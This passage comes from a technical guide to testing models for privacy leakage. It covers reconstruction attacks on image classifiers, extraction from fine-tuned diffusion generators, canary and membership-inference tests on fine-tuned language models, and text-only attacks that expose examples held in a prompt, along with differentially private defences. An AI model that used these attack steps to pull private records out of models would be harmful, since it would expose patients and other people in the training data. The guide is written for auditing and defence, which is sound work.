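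Maciazek and Allison removed both requirements. Their attacker has the published weights and knows the training recipe, the size of the training set and what kind of images it contains, but has none of the images and doesn't know the random starting weights. The attacker:

1. draws 2.56 million training sets of the right size from similar images;
2. trains a shadow model on each, using saved backbone features to save time;
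3. trains the reconstructor to take a shadow model's parameters and output a picture close to one of its training images, usually for a class the attacker chooses;
4. gives the reconstructor the target model's parameters.

Training the reconstructor took up to 72 hours on one consumer graphics card. The table shows how often it succeeded at an FPR of 1%. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

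| Dataset | The model's task | TPR with 10 training images | TPR with 40 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Identify one of ten digits | 43% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Identify one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle | 22% | 4.5% |
| CelebA | Recognise one person | 39% | 4.3% |

Ten training images means one per class for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and one photograph of the person plus nine of other people for CelebA. The simplified classifier that stores class averages helps explain the steep fall. When a class has one image, its average is that image, but when it has four, the attacker has to work out the individual images from their average.

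The hospital has ten scans per disease, so this attack would probably recover less from its model than from the 40-image models. But a disease with only one or two patients would be much closer to the 10-image case, even if the other diseases had hundreds. Training only a linear head would not make the hospital's model safe. The CIFAR-10 models in this study had linear heads with 12,810 parameters, only slightly larger than the hospital's.

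The attacker's images don't have to match the training data closely. A reconstructor trained on CIFAR-100 images with random labels still had a TPR of 17% and an FPR of 4.4% against CIFAR-10 models. Stopping the model's training after one pass through the data didn't noticeably reduce the attack's success. Larger random starting weights reduced it, but weights large enough to stop the attack also made the classifier much less accurate.

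The recovered pictures were 32 or 64 pixels across. If a CT image covers 35 centimetres, each pixel in a 64-pixel-wide reconstruction covers more than 5 millimetres, so the reconstruction would miss small details. It might still show the shape of the chest or a large tumour.

### How to judge a reconstruction

The reconstructor may have learned what disease C usually looks like, so a convincing picture of a diseased lung could be a typical example rather than a picture of a particular patient.

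Maciazek and Allison count a reconstruction as a success if its mean squared error (the average squared difference in pixel values) from at least one relevant training image is below a threshold. Their default threshold is the average error between an image and its nearest neighbour in a separate part of the dataset. To measure false positives, they give the reconstructor random parameters that vary in the same way as real ones, then check whether the output matches an unrelated training set.

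With 40 CIFAR-10 images and the default threshold, 38% of the reconstructions made from random parameters counted as successes. The rates in the table use stricter thresholds that hold this false positive rate (FPR) at 1%.

A success rate without a false positive rate (FPR) becomes less informative as the training set grows. Suppose one typical-looking scan is close enough to 2% of all disease C scans to count as a match. An attacker who returned that scan for every model, without looking at the weights, would succeed against 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of models trained on ten scans of the disease and 87% of models trained on a hundred. The FPR would be just as high, which shows that the attack extracts no information from the model.

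Using a classifier to score reconstructions can overstate how well an attack works. Studies of model inversion often train a second classifier on the same private data and count a reconstructed face as a success if that classifier assigns it to the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) re-examined 27 attack set-ups and found that many of these successes did not look like the person. An image can have features that lead both the attacked model and the second classifier to assign it to the right person, even if the face doesn't resemble them.

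The hospital can measure both rates with the 1,000 models it is already training for the membership test. It would train a reconstructor on outside lung scans, produce one picture per disease from each model, and compare that picture with the scans of the ten patients used in training and the ten left out. If the pictures match the left-out patients as often as the training patients, they show only what the disease looks like.

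Pixel error is a crude measure because a blurred average can score better than a sharp copy that has shifted slightly. Oz and colleagues note that no single way of comparing images is best. The hospital should therefore also ask a radiologist to match reconstructions to patients without knowing who was in the training set.

Training the shadow models takes the most compute. The hospital can't reuse saved features with FiLM, and at one minute per model, 2.56 million models would take nearly five years on one processor. The hospital could test a head-only version first. A successful attack would be a strong warning, but a failed one wouldn't show that the FiLM version is safe.

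### Extracting pictures from fine-tuned image generators

Unlike a classifier, an image generator doesn't have to be inverted to produce a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, usually following a text prompt. With a few photographs, a user can fine-tune one to draw a particular person, object or artistic style. DreamBooth, a popular method, updates most of the model's parameters, while LoRA produces a small file that people can share online. A hospital might use either method to generate extra scans of a rare disease.

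*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that earlier extraction attacks on diffusion models relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or several models trained on different parts of the data. Publishing a fine-tuned generator gives attackers another kind of help, because they can compare it with the public model it came from.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, built an attack called FineXtract on this comparison. They treat fine-tuning as a partial move from the pretrained model's range of pictures towards the fine-tuning pictures. If ε is the noise the pretrained model predicts in an image and ε′ is the fine-tuned model's prediction, the attacker continues in the same direction:

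ε_q = ε′ + (w − 1)(ε′ − ε).

At w = 3, the attacker takes the change that fine-tuning made to the prediction and adds it twice more, which steers the generator towards the fine-tuning pictures. If w is too large, the output becomes unrealistic. An attacker who knows the training caption can use a version of the formula that compares the fine-tuned model's prediction given the caption with the pretrained model's prediction given no caption.

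The attacker then generates fifty pictures for every training picture, groups similar ones, and keeps the most central picture in each group. Pictures the model has memorised should recur, while other outputs vary.

Wu and colleagues scored matches with a copy-detection model that rates similarity from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of training pictures recovered at a strict threshold of 0.7 and a loose one of 0.6.

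| Fine-tuning pictures | DreamBooth, strict | DreamBooth, loose | LoRA, strict | LoRA, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 photographs of an object | 25% | 45% | 4% | 18% |
| 10 paintings by one artist | 6% | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| Training sets of ten public models on Hugging Face | 13% | 38% | 2% | 11% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack extracts about 20% of the data in most cases, but most of the LoRA results are lower. Still, the attack roughly doubled the success rate of simpler methods in most cases, and it worked on models that real users had published.

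These success rates also need a comparison, because two photographs of the same toy may resemble each other even if the model learned from only one of them. A tester should leave some photographs of the object out of fine-tuning and count how often the extracted pictures match the ones left out.

A generator can also expose someone without copying a photograph, because face recognition may link a newly generated picture to the real person. *IDDM* (2026) treats this risk separately from the leakage of training photographs.

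### What makes copying more likely

FineXtract worked better when the fine-tuning set was smaller and when the attacker generated more images. Its success also varied with the base model. In a test on four artists with DreamBooth, the loose success rate was 35% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 25% for the larger SDXL and 5% for AltDiffusion, a multilingual model.

Repeating a picture in the training data strengthens copying. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, planted fifty pictures in the training data for LoRA files and repeated each one fifty times. On celebrity faces with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average similarity between generated pictures and the planted originals was 0.93, compared with 0.53 when they removed duplicates before training. These average similarities aren't comparable with FineXtract's success rates. Yu and colleagues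 used so much repetition because LoRA files otherwise memorise relatively weakly. They also cite earlier work in which LoRA files of higher rank, which have more parameters, memorised more.

Few-shot fine-tuning repeats images even when the training set contains no duplicates. If a user trains on five photographs for 1,000 steps, with one photograph per step, the model processes each one 200 times.

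The number of training steps therefore matters. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 pictures. Memorisation began when a gap opened between the model's error on held-out pictures and its error on the training pictures. By the end of training, generated pictures were twice as similar to their nearest training pictures. A developer can watch for this gap, although someone with only five photographs has few to hold out.

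In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) studied how a model learns to copy a single picture. They kept Stable Diffusion 2.1 fixed and trained only a few vectors that steer it towards that picture. The model first produced varied pictures of the right subject, and only much later reproduced the original. Fine visual detail typically took about 21 times as many training steps as the general content to get halfway to its final accuracy.

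This suggests stopping after the generator has learned the subject but before it copies the picture. However, the gap can shrink or disappear for pictures very unlike the pretraining data, which may include CT scans if the model learned from web images. Details can also leak early in ordinary LoRA training. In one example in *T-LoRA* (2025), a generator learning to draw a particular cat reproduced a flower from the training data after 200 steps, before it could draw the cat correctly. A developer who stops early should still run an extraction test on the exact file they will publish.

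## Testing what a language model reveals of its fine-tuning texts and prompt examples

Memorisation is easier to measure in text than in images, because a phone number in a model's output either matches a patient's or doesn't, while a reconstructed scan can resemble the patient's scan more or less closely. Suppose the hospital wants a language model to draft radiology reports. It could fine-tune the model on past reports or put a few in the prompt as examples. Either way, the hospital can plant an invented secret in those reports and check how close the model comes to revealing it.

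### Planting a secret

A canary is an artificial record that a tester adds to the training data. The hospital might pick a number at random from 1,024 possibilities, add the sentence "The test patient's locker code is 0613" to one report, and fine-tune the model as usual. The tester then computes the probability the model gives this sentence with each of the 1,024 numbers in turn, and ranks the numbers from most to least probable. The planted number's exposure is

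exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

If the planted number ranks 4th, its exposure is log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 4 = 10 − 2 = 8. First place would give 10 and last place 0. An attacker who tried the numbers in the model's order would find the planted one on the fourth attempt, instead of after about 512 attempts on average without the model.

If the model has memorised nothing, the planted number is equally likely to take any rank, because the tester chose it at random. Its chance of ranking in the top four, for example, is 1 in 256. The average exposure is then about 1/ln 2, or 1.44, which *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline. Single results vary by about as much as the average itself, so one canary proves little. With twenty independent canaries, an average above about 2.1 would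 be fair evidence of memorisation.

Twenty canaries are a lot to add to fifty reports, so the hospital can instead fine-tune twenty test copies of the model, each with one canary containing a newly chosen number. To imitate a patient with eight reports, the tester can plant the same canary sentence eight times.

Extractability is a stricter test. A secret is extractable with k tokens (words or word pieces) of context if the model, given a prefix of k tokens and always picking the most probable next token, continues with exactly that secret. Here, the tester would enter "The test patient's locker code is" and see whether the model continues with "0613". The prefix should be the words that came before the secret in training, because a tester who could choose any prefix could include the secret itself.

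A number that ranks 4th would usually fail this test, even though an attacker could find it in four guesses. Extraction can also succeed without memorisation if the secret is predictable. A model may complete "follow-up in six" with "weeks" without having processed that patient's report, so the planted secret should be long and random.

### Comparing the model with its base

A tester can't rank a real report against equally likely alternatives, because some reports are more predictable than others. "No acute abnormality" is probable under any medical language model, whether or not the hospital trained on that report. The public base model shows how predictable a text was before fine-tuning. For a text of L tokens, the attacker computes

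score = (1/L) Σ [log p_adapted(token) − log p_base(token)],

where each p is the probability a model gives to the next token in the text.

Suppose a routine report has an average log-probability of −1.0 under the adapted model and −1.1 under the base model, while an unusual report has −2.0 and −2.8. An attack that uses only the adapted model would pick the routine report as more likely to be in the fine-tuning data. An attack that compares the two models would pick the unusual report, because fine-tuning raised its score by 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the routine report.

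Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PrivAuditor*, fine-tuned Llama-7B with LoRA on documents about companies' positions on climate policy, then tested 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Comparison with the base model raised the AUC from 0.575 to 0.735. An attack that used the model's weights directly reached 0.728, so access to the weights gave the attacker no advantage here beyond knowing which base model to use. A published LoRA file has to identify its base model so that people can run it.

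A shadow model can be a better comparison than the base model. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia 1B with LoRA on chat dialogues and their summaries, an attack that used the base model for comparison had an AUC of 0.51. RMIA reached 0.86 with one shadow model fine-tuned on other dialogues from the same collection. Fine-tuning on dialogues presumably makes all dialogues more probable, including those not in the training data, and a shadow model corrects for this. The hospital should therefore test with both the public base model and a shadow model fine-tuned on a partner clinic's reports.

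The 2026 attack by Jawad and colleagues, described earlier, addresses the same problem without a shadow model. It compares only the hard tokens, which are those to which the adapted model gives the lowest probabilities. Fine-tuning on any radiology reports should teach a model their stock phrases, but a rare drug name or an odd turn of phrase is likely to become more probable only if the model processed that particular text.

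If 17 of 20 hard tokens are more probable under the adapted model than under the base model, the score is 0.85. The size of each increase doesn't matter, so a few large changes can't dominate the result. But 20 tokens allow only 21 different scores, which makes it harder to set a threshold for a very low FPR.

The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1% for two small models on two collections of clinical notes, one of them synthetic. Comparing with the base model raises the TPR, and using only hard tokens raises it further.

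| Notes and model | Adapted model only (loss) | All tokens compared with base | Hard tokens compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 31% | 39% | 43% |
| Clinical notes, Qwen-3-0.6B | 26% | 28% | 38% |
| Synthetic notes, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2.3% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Synthetic notes, Qwen-3-0.6B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The attack's advantage is smaller when the tester allows more false positives. At an FPR of 10%, the attack and the all-token comparison each found 71% of members in the clinical notes with LLaMA. On film reviews, the all-token comparison had the higher AUC. Running both takes little extra compute, since they use the same two sets of probabilities.

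### How the fine-tuning methods compare

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of adapting Llama-7B to the climate documents without differential privacy, training for five epochs, or passes through the data. The full collection has 11,159 documents. Prefix tuning, one of the methods, keeps the model fixed and trains vectors that each layer processes as if they came before the text. The AUCs are for the attack that compares all tokens with the base model.

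| Method | AUC | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.648 | 67.1% |
| LoRA | 0.735 | 67.4% |
| Attention parameters of the top two layers | 0.788 | 66.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.882 | 67.7% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 49.3%. Every method raised it by about the same amount, so full fine-tuning leaked far more for almost no extra accuracy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training more parameters increases the risk, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. With OPT-6.7B on the same documents, the AUC was 0.751 for full fine-tuning and 0.747 for LoRA.

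With only 2,790 training documents, full fine-tuning of OPT-6.7B leaked more than LoRA (AUC 0.794 versus 0.760) and was less accurate (42% versus 53%). That dataset is still more than fifty times the size of the hospital's, so these AUCs may understate the hospital's risk.

Stopping training early reduced leakage more than switching fine-tuning methods did. After two epochs of LoRA, OPT-6.7B had an AUC of 0.685 and an accuracy of 65.3%. Three more epochs raised the AUC to 0.747 but the accuracy to only 67.1%. Larger models leaked more, and under full fine-tuning the AUC rose from 0.699 at 125 million parameters to 0.767 at 6.7 billion.

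Data with a rigid format seemed to leak less. On a collection of database commands, the same attack against Llama-7B with LoRA had an AUC of 0.62. Many of the non-members it misclassified were almost identical in form to members, such as commands to delete rows from different tables. Reports that follow a strict template might be harder to tell apart for the same reason, though a free-text comment at the end could still make one distinguishable.

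The more recent benchmark by Marek and colleagues adds canaries to the comparison. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on six text collections for up to 32 epochs, choosing settings that gave the methods similar error on new text. They put a random ten-token canary before 1% of the training texts and ranked it against 256 unused ones, so the highest possible exposure was about 8. In the table, "familiar" text comes from the same sources as the pretraining data, and "unfamiliar" text is the chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles. The AUCs are again for an attack that uses the base model.

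| Method | Trained parameters | Exposure, familiar | Exposure, unfamiliar | AUC, familiar | AUC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion | 6.0 | 6.3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Prefix tuning | 130 million | 7.4 | 6.7 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Head only | 100 million | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LoRA | 1 million | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

An exposure of 7.4 means that the planted canary typically ranked first or second, while 3.0 means it ranked about 30th. In their discussion, Marek and colleagues call prefix tuning the least vulnerable to extraction, but it had the highest exposure in their measurements. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Llama-7B, prefix tuning leaked less than LoRA. The results may differ because Marek and colleagues' prefix tuning trained 130 times as many parameters as their LoRA.

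Head-only training shows why a tester shouldn't rely on canaries alone. Canary exposure was low, perhaps because a head can't change how the model processes earlier words, but the membership attack was nearly perfect. A hospital that ran only the canary test could have released a model that let an attacker identify almost everyone in its training data.

An attacker with a shadow model would remove most of the advantage that makes LoRA look safest in this table. RMIA with one shadow model had an AUC that rounded to 1.00 in 23 of the 24 combinations of method and text collection. The exception was LoRA on the dialogues, at 0.86.

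A low attack score can also mean that the model hardly learned anything. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, a different model, the same attack against LoRA averaged only about 0.55. But the LoRA-tuned model's error on new dialogues was almost the same as after training with extremely heavy privacy noise, and clearly higher than after training with moderate noise. Before concluding that a method protects privacy well, the hospital should check that the model can do the task.

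### Examples in a prompt

Suppose the hospital instead uses in-context learning, with four reports in the prompt, each labelled "urgent" or "not urgent". If an attacker submits one of those reports as a new case, the model can match it to the copy in the prompt and repeat that copy's label. Each report is also a quarter of the task data the hospital has given the model.

An attacker who sees output probabilities can test whether a report is in the prompt without using shadow models. The attacker submits the report and checks the probability of its correct label, which tends to be higher if the report is in the prompt. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) gave a small version of GPT-3 one example per prompt and tested that example against fifty others. The average AUC over 100 prompts was 0.84.

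In a later comparison, *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with four examples per prompt. For each task, they tried 1,000 prompts, kept the fifty most accurate that shared no examples, and compared these with fine-tuned models of similar accuracy. The table shows the average TPR.

| Task | Prompt, FPR 0.1% | Fine-tuning, FPR 0.1% | Prompt, FPR 1% | Fine-tuning, FPR 1% |
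|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 22% | 0.1% | 43% | 1.1% |
| Inference from short texts (CB) | 27% | 5.1% | 38% | 11% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 14% | 0.2% | 23% | 1.8% |
| Question types (TREC) | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.9% | 2.3% |

The results varied widely from prompt to prompt because each attack had only four members to find. CB has only 250 training examples, so an FPR of 0.1% allows no false positives. On TREC, the gap was small and reversed at an FPR of 10%, where the attack found 22% of prompt examples and 26% of fine-tuning examples. GPT-2 was much less accurate on TREC than on the other tasks.

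With a true-positive rate of 22% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a blind search of a large archive would still produce mostly false positives. But if an insurer already had reason to think there was a 1 in 10 chance that a patient's data was in the prompt, a positive result would raise that chance to about 96%.

At similar accuracy, a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters leaked more about its prompt examples than the larger GPT-2 XL did. Zhu and colleagues saw the opposite effect of model size in fine-tuning. Duan and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a few examples, so their answers differ less between members and non-members.

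### Attacks that use only text

Many services return words without probabilities. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, tested four attacks that work with words alone:

- The Gap attack labels a text a member if the model classifies it correctly.
- The Inquiry attack asks the model whether it has seen the text before.
- The Repeat attack enters the first three words of the text, asks the model to continue, and measures how close the continuation is to the original.
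- The Brainwash attack presents the text with a wrong label again and again, and counts how many repetitions it takes before the model adopts the wrong label. Texts from the prompt tend to need more.

The Brainwash attack works even if the service outputs only "urgent" or "not urgent". It estimates the model's confidence from the number of repetitions, much as an attacker can estimate an image classifier's confidence by adding noise until the label changes.

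Wen and colleagues ran each attack 500 times with one member and one non-member, on three datasets and four models. They report the advantage, which is the TPR minus the FPR, so guessing scores zero and a perfect attack scores 100%. With one example in the prompt, the Brainwash attack scored close to 100% in five of six tests on LLaMA and Vicuna, which each have 7 billion parameters. On GPT-3.5, the Inquiry and Gap attacks scored close to zero, but one of the stronger attacks scored over 60% on TREC.

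Both of the stronger attacks weakened as the prompt grew from one example to six. Their success also depended on where an example appeared in the prompt. In one test on GPT-3.5 with six examples, the advantage was 27.6% for the first example and 21.6% for the third. Examples near the end were often the most exposed. The hospital could therefore put its most sensitive example in the middle, but this would lower the risk only slightly and may make the model less accurate.

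Telling the model not to mention its examples didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the Repeat attack stronger. Having another model reword every answer weakened the Repeat attack, but rewording can't hide a one-word label. Newer versions of GPT-3.5 resisted some attacks better and others worse. All the models in these experiments are now old, so the hospital should test the exact model and prompt it plans to use.

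That test takes little compute because it requires no training. The hospital could build 1,000 prompts, each containing the reports of four patients chosen at random from the hundred already in its test pool, and submit all hundred patients' reports with each prompt. This would produce 4,000 member scores and 96,000 non-member scores. Each patient would be in only about forty prompts, so the hospital would need more prompts to measure one patient's risk precisely.

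Some services retrieve the examples most similar to each query from a larger store. This puts everyone whose data is in the store at risk, not just four patients. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) presents two attacks on such services that submit the opening parts of a text as queries. One uses a separate reference model to estimate the target's loss, and the other replaces the reference model with a weighted average. The attacks can work with only a paraphrase of the stored text, and with few queries they often did better than three earlier attacks. An insurer might therefore be able to use a patient's summary letter to test whether the original report is in the store.

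### Private answers by noisy voting

Spreading the examples over several prompts can weaken these attacks. Suppose the hospital has fifty prompts with different patients in each, and averages their probabilities. If a patient's own prompt gives the correct label 95% and the other 49 give it 80%, the average is 80.3%, which is hard to tell from 80%. In 2024 experiments by Duan and colleagues, averaging or majority voting brought their attack close to guessing. But without added noise, this doesn't guarantee privacy, because a single patient's example could still decide a close vote.

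*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) describes DP-ICL, a form of differentially private voting. A hospital using it would divide its examples into groups with no patient in common, make one prompt from each group, and ask the model the same question with each prompt. It would then count the answers as votes, add random noise to each label's count, and return the label with the highest total. Each patient can change only one vote, so the noise needs to be just large enough to hide one vote.

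If a patient has several reports, the hospital should put them all in the same group. The patient then still controls only one vote, so the same guarantee covers all of their reports. Privacy definitions that protect a single example, such as the one in *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), don't automatically protect all of a patient's reports together.

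Fifty patients are too few for this to work well. Suppose the hospital makes ten groups of five, and a new report gets eight votes for "urgent" and two for "not urgent". With a standard choice of noise (drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale 2/ε) and ε = 1 for this answer, the wrong label wins about 6% of the time. But the privacy loss adds up with every answer. To give 100 answers at a total ε of 1, simple addition allows only ε = 0.01 for each, and the wrong label then wins 49% of the time. Even with tighter methods of adding up the loss, the answers from ten groups would still be nearly random.

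PromptPATE, which Duan and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper, removes the limit on the number of answers. The hospital:

1. makes a separate prompt from each group of private examples;
2. has all the prompts vote on the labels of a few public texts, such as published sample reports;
3. discards texts on which the prompts disagree too much, and adds noise to the votes on the rest;
4. puts the public texts and their winning labels in a new prompt, and deletes the private ones.

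Users query only the new prompt. It contains no patient's text, and the private data influence it only through the noisy votes, so further queries add no privacy loss. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works with commercial services.

With GPT-3 on film-review sentiment, PromptPATE was 92.7% accurate at ε = 0.147 and δ = 0.000001, compared with 95.2% without privacy. This very strong guarantee caps the TPR at about 0.116% when the FPR is 0.1%. The public texts came from a different source than the private reviews. However, the film-review dataset has thousands of training examples, enough to form many groups. A pretrained model may also judge film reviews well without any private examples, so the 92.7% doesn't show how much the private data contributed. The hospital should measure its own model's accuracy with no examples, and add private examples only if they raise it.

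*Private PoEtry* (2026) multiplies the groups' probabilities together instead of counting votes, so a confident group has more influence than an uncertain one. It reports substantially higher accuracy than earlier private prompting methods on five benchmarks covering text, mathematics and images with text.

*Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2024) instead randomises the label of each example before it enters the prompt. With five diseases and ε = 1, the standard method keeps the true label with probability e/(e + 4), or about 40%, and otherwise replaces it with one of the other four. This hides a patient's diagnosis but not the text of the report, so an attacker could still find out that the patient's report was in the prompt.

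If the hospital can fine-tune the model, it can also use DP-SGD to train a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that replaces written examples. Duan and colleagues found that this method matched the accuracy of private fine-tuning on simpler tasks, with far fewer parameters to train. Many commercial services don't allow soft prompt training because it requires access to the model's gradients.

### Private synthetic examples

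Voting works for labels, but a hospital that wants drafted reports needs example reports, and prompts from different groups will rarely produce the same whole paragraph. The hospital can instead generate artificial reports one word at a time. The model gives probabilities for the next word with each group's prompt, and the hospital combines them, adds noise, picks a word and repeats. The finished reports go in the prompt in place of real ones. As with PromptPATE, the privacy loss occurs only once, when the hospital creates the examples. But a 200-word report takes 200 noisy choices, so the hospital needs many private examples for the text to make sense.

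Wen and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, using only one private example for each generation. It produced strings of unrelated words. The Repeat attack's performance fell almost to the level of guessing, but the Brainwash attack still had an advantage of 22.8%.

When δ is zero, a differential privacy guarantee at ε caps the advantage at (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which reaches 22.8% at ε = 0.46. The result is therefore compatible with any valid guarantee at that ε or above, and doesn't show that differential privacy failed. An instruction not to reveal examples and a filter that reworded answers together reduced the advantage of a combined attack from 59% without defences to 11%, but the filter helped mainly against the Repeat attack.

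Nonsense examples are also unlikely to help the model. If the hospital needs only four examples, a radiologist could write four fictional reports, taking care not to base them on recognisable patients. The hospital should compare that prompt's accuracy with that of any private method before it uses real reports.

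## Inferring private attributes and re-identifying people

Attribute inference uses a model to work out a missing fact about a person. For example, an insurer who already holds most of a patient's record might use a model to infer the patient's HIV status or whether they carry a gene variant. This attack is hard to test for because the tester has to estimate how often the insurer would have guessed right without the model.

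### Trying each possible value

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, attacked a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The model is a linear regression, a weighted sum of inputs such as age, height, weight, race and the patient's variants of both genes. The attacker has the model, the patient's demographic details and the dose the patient actually takes. To infer a gene variant, the attacker:

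1. lists every complete record that fits the known details, trying each variant and each value of anything else unknown;
2. runs each record through the model to get a predicted dose;
3. weights each record by how common its unknown values are in the population, multiplied by how probable the patient's real dose would be if that prediction were right, allowing for the model's published error;
4. adds up the weights for each variant and picks the largest total.

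In an invented example, 36% of people have the G/G combination of VKORC1, 35% have A/G and 29% have A/A. For this patient, the model predicts doses of 40, 30 and 20 milligrams a week respectively, with a standard error of 10. The patient takes 22. Weighting each combination's share by how well its predicted dose fits the actual one gives 0.07, 0.25 and 0.28, so the probability of A/A rises from 29% to about 47%. Without the model, the attacker would have guessed G/G, the most common combination.

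The real model was trained on data from 2,644 patients. Fredrikson and colleagues guessed patients' VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common genotype was right 75% of the time, and the attack did no better.

The attack predicted VKORC1 only about 3 percentage points more accurately for the training patients than for other patients. Most of the 22-point gain therefore came from the relationship between the gene and the dose, which applies to anyone who takes warfarin. A regression trained directly to predict the gene variant was about 5 points more accurate than the attack, so an attacker with enough data on other warfarin patients would not need the dosing model.

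### Would the guess have worked without the model?

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that most apparent attribute leakage is just imputation, which means filling in a missing value from the known ones. They tested four attacks that use only a model's outputs. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks. The fourth attack combined the model's confidence with imputation and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

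Suppose the hospital's model takes as input a form that includes smoking status, and an attack infers that status correctly for 80% of patients. The tester trains an ordinary classifier on another clinic's records to predict smoking from age, sex and diagnosis, and this classifier is right 78% of the time. Attacking the model adds 2 percentage points of accuracy, which is an advantage of (0.80 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.09.

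Among fifty patients, that is 40 correct guesses instead of 39. Even with 1,000 patients, the gain could be luck. If the attack corrects 60 of the baseline's mistakes but guesses wrong on 40 patients the baseline got right, the net gain is 20 patients, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) = 10.

A sound test needs three success rates:

| Who guesses | About whom | Success in the example |
|---|---|---|
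| Attacker with the model | Training patients | 80% |
| Attacker with the same information but no model | Training patients | 78% |
| Attacker with the model | Similar patients left out of training | To be measured |

The gap between the top two rows measures how much releasing the model adds to the attacker's knowledge. To see the added risk to a patient from taking part, compare the top and bottom rows. If the bottom row is also 80%, the attacker has learned something about smokers in general from the model, and staying out of the dataset would not have protected anyone. The hospital can measure the bottom row with the test models it has already trained, since each patient's data was left out of about half of them.

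The baseline must use all the information the attacker has except the model. Fredrikson and colleagues' attacker knew the patient's dose, but their 36% baseline did not use it, so the attacker's measured improvement over the baseline includes some of what the dose alone would reveal.

A model can still leak private attributes when the attacker knows little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans trained a network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Out of 10,000 patients in the training data, the attacker then picked the 100 who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of patients were Hispanic. The table shows the share of picks that were right, by the number of similar records the attacker already had. The attacks in the last two columns also use imputation.

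| Attacker's own records | Imputation alone | With the model's outputs | With the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model hardly helped an attacker who had 5,000 records, but access to its weights doubled the success of an attacker who had only fifty. This matters for a rare disease because few outsiders have comparable records and the hospital plans to publish its model's weights. However, a model adapted to fifty scans has learned much less about its population than one trained on 50,000 records.

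A weak baseline can exaggerate the leak. In a second experiment, on US census records, the target attribute was whether a person was Asian. With 50 records, 55% of imputation's picks were correct, but with 500 records only 25% were. More data should not make imputation worse, so the 500-record version was probably badly trained. Comparing it with the weights-based attack, which scored 85% in the same setting, therefore overstates how much the model leaked.

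Jayaraman and Evans also tried removing the exposed patients from the training data. In the Texas data, the weights-based attack had identified with high confidence about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation had rated unlikely to be Hispanic. After they retrained the model without these patients, about 23 of them were still exposed, along with 11 others. Differential privacy at ε = 1 left the attack's success about the same, because it limits the risk a patient takes on by being in the training data but not what the model reveals about similar people.

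Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy protected gene variants at ε = 1 or below. But in their simulated trials, models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary fixed dosing. The noise presumably obscured the link between gene and dose, which both the attack and accurate dosing rely on.

### Inferring facts about the whole dataset

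A fact about a whole population can be confidential. For example, a hospital might not want to disclose what share of its patients have HIV. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested property inference on language models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. They built training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, then tried to recover that share from the models.

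The simpler attack needs only the text the model generates. The attacker prompts the model with three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", generates 2,000 continuations of each, labels the patient in each continuation as male, female or unclear, and counts the labels. In the other attack, the attacker fine-tunes at least 35 shadow models on data with known shares of male and female patients, records how often words such as "her" and "ovaries" appear in their output, and trains a small model to estimate the gender share from those word frequencies.

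The table gives the average error for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points. Always answering 50% would give an average error of 13.3.

| Attack | Trained on the whole conversation | Trained only on the doctor's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Counting generated patients | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Word frequencies with shadow models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

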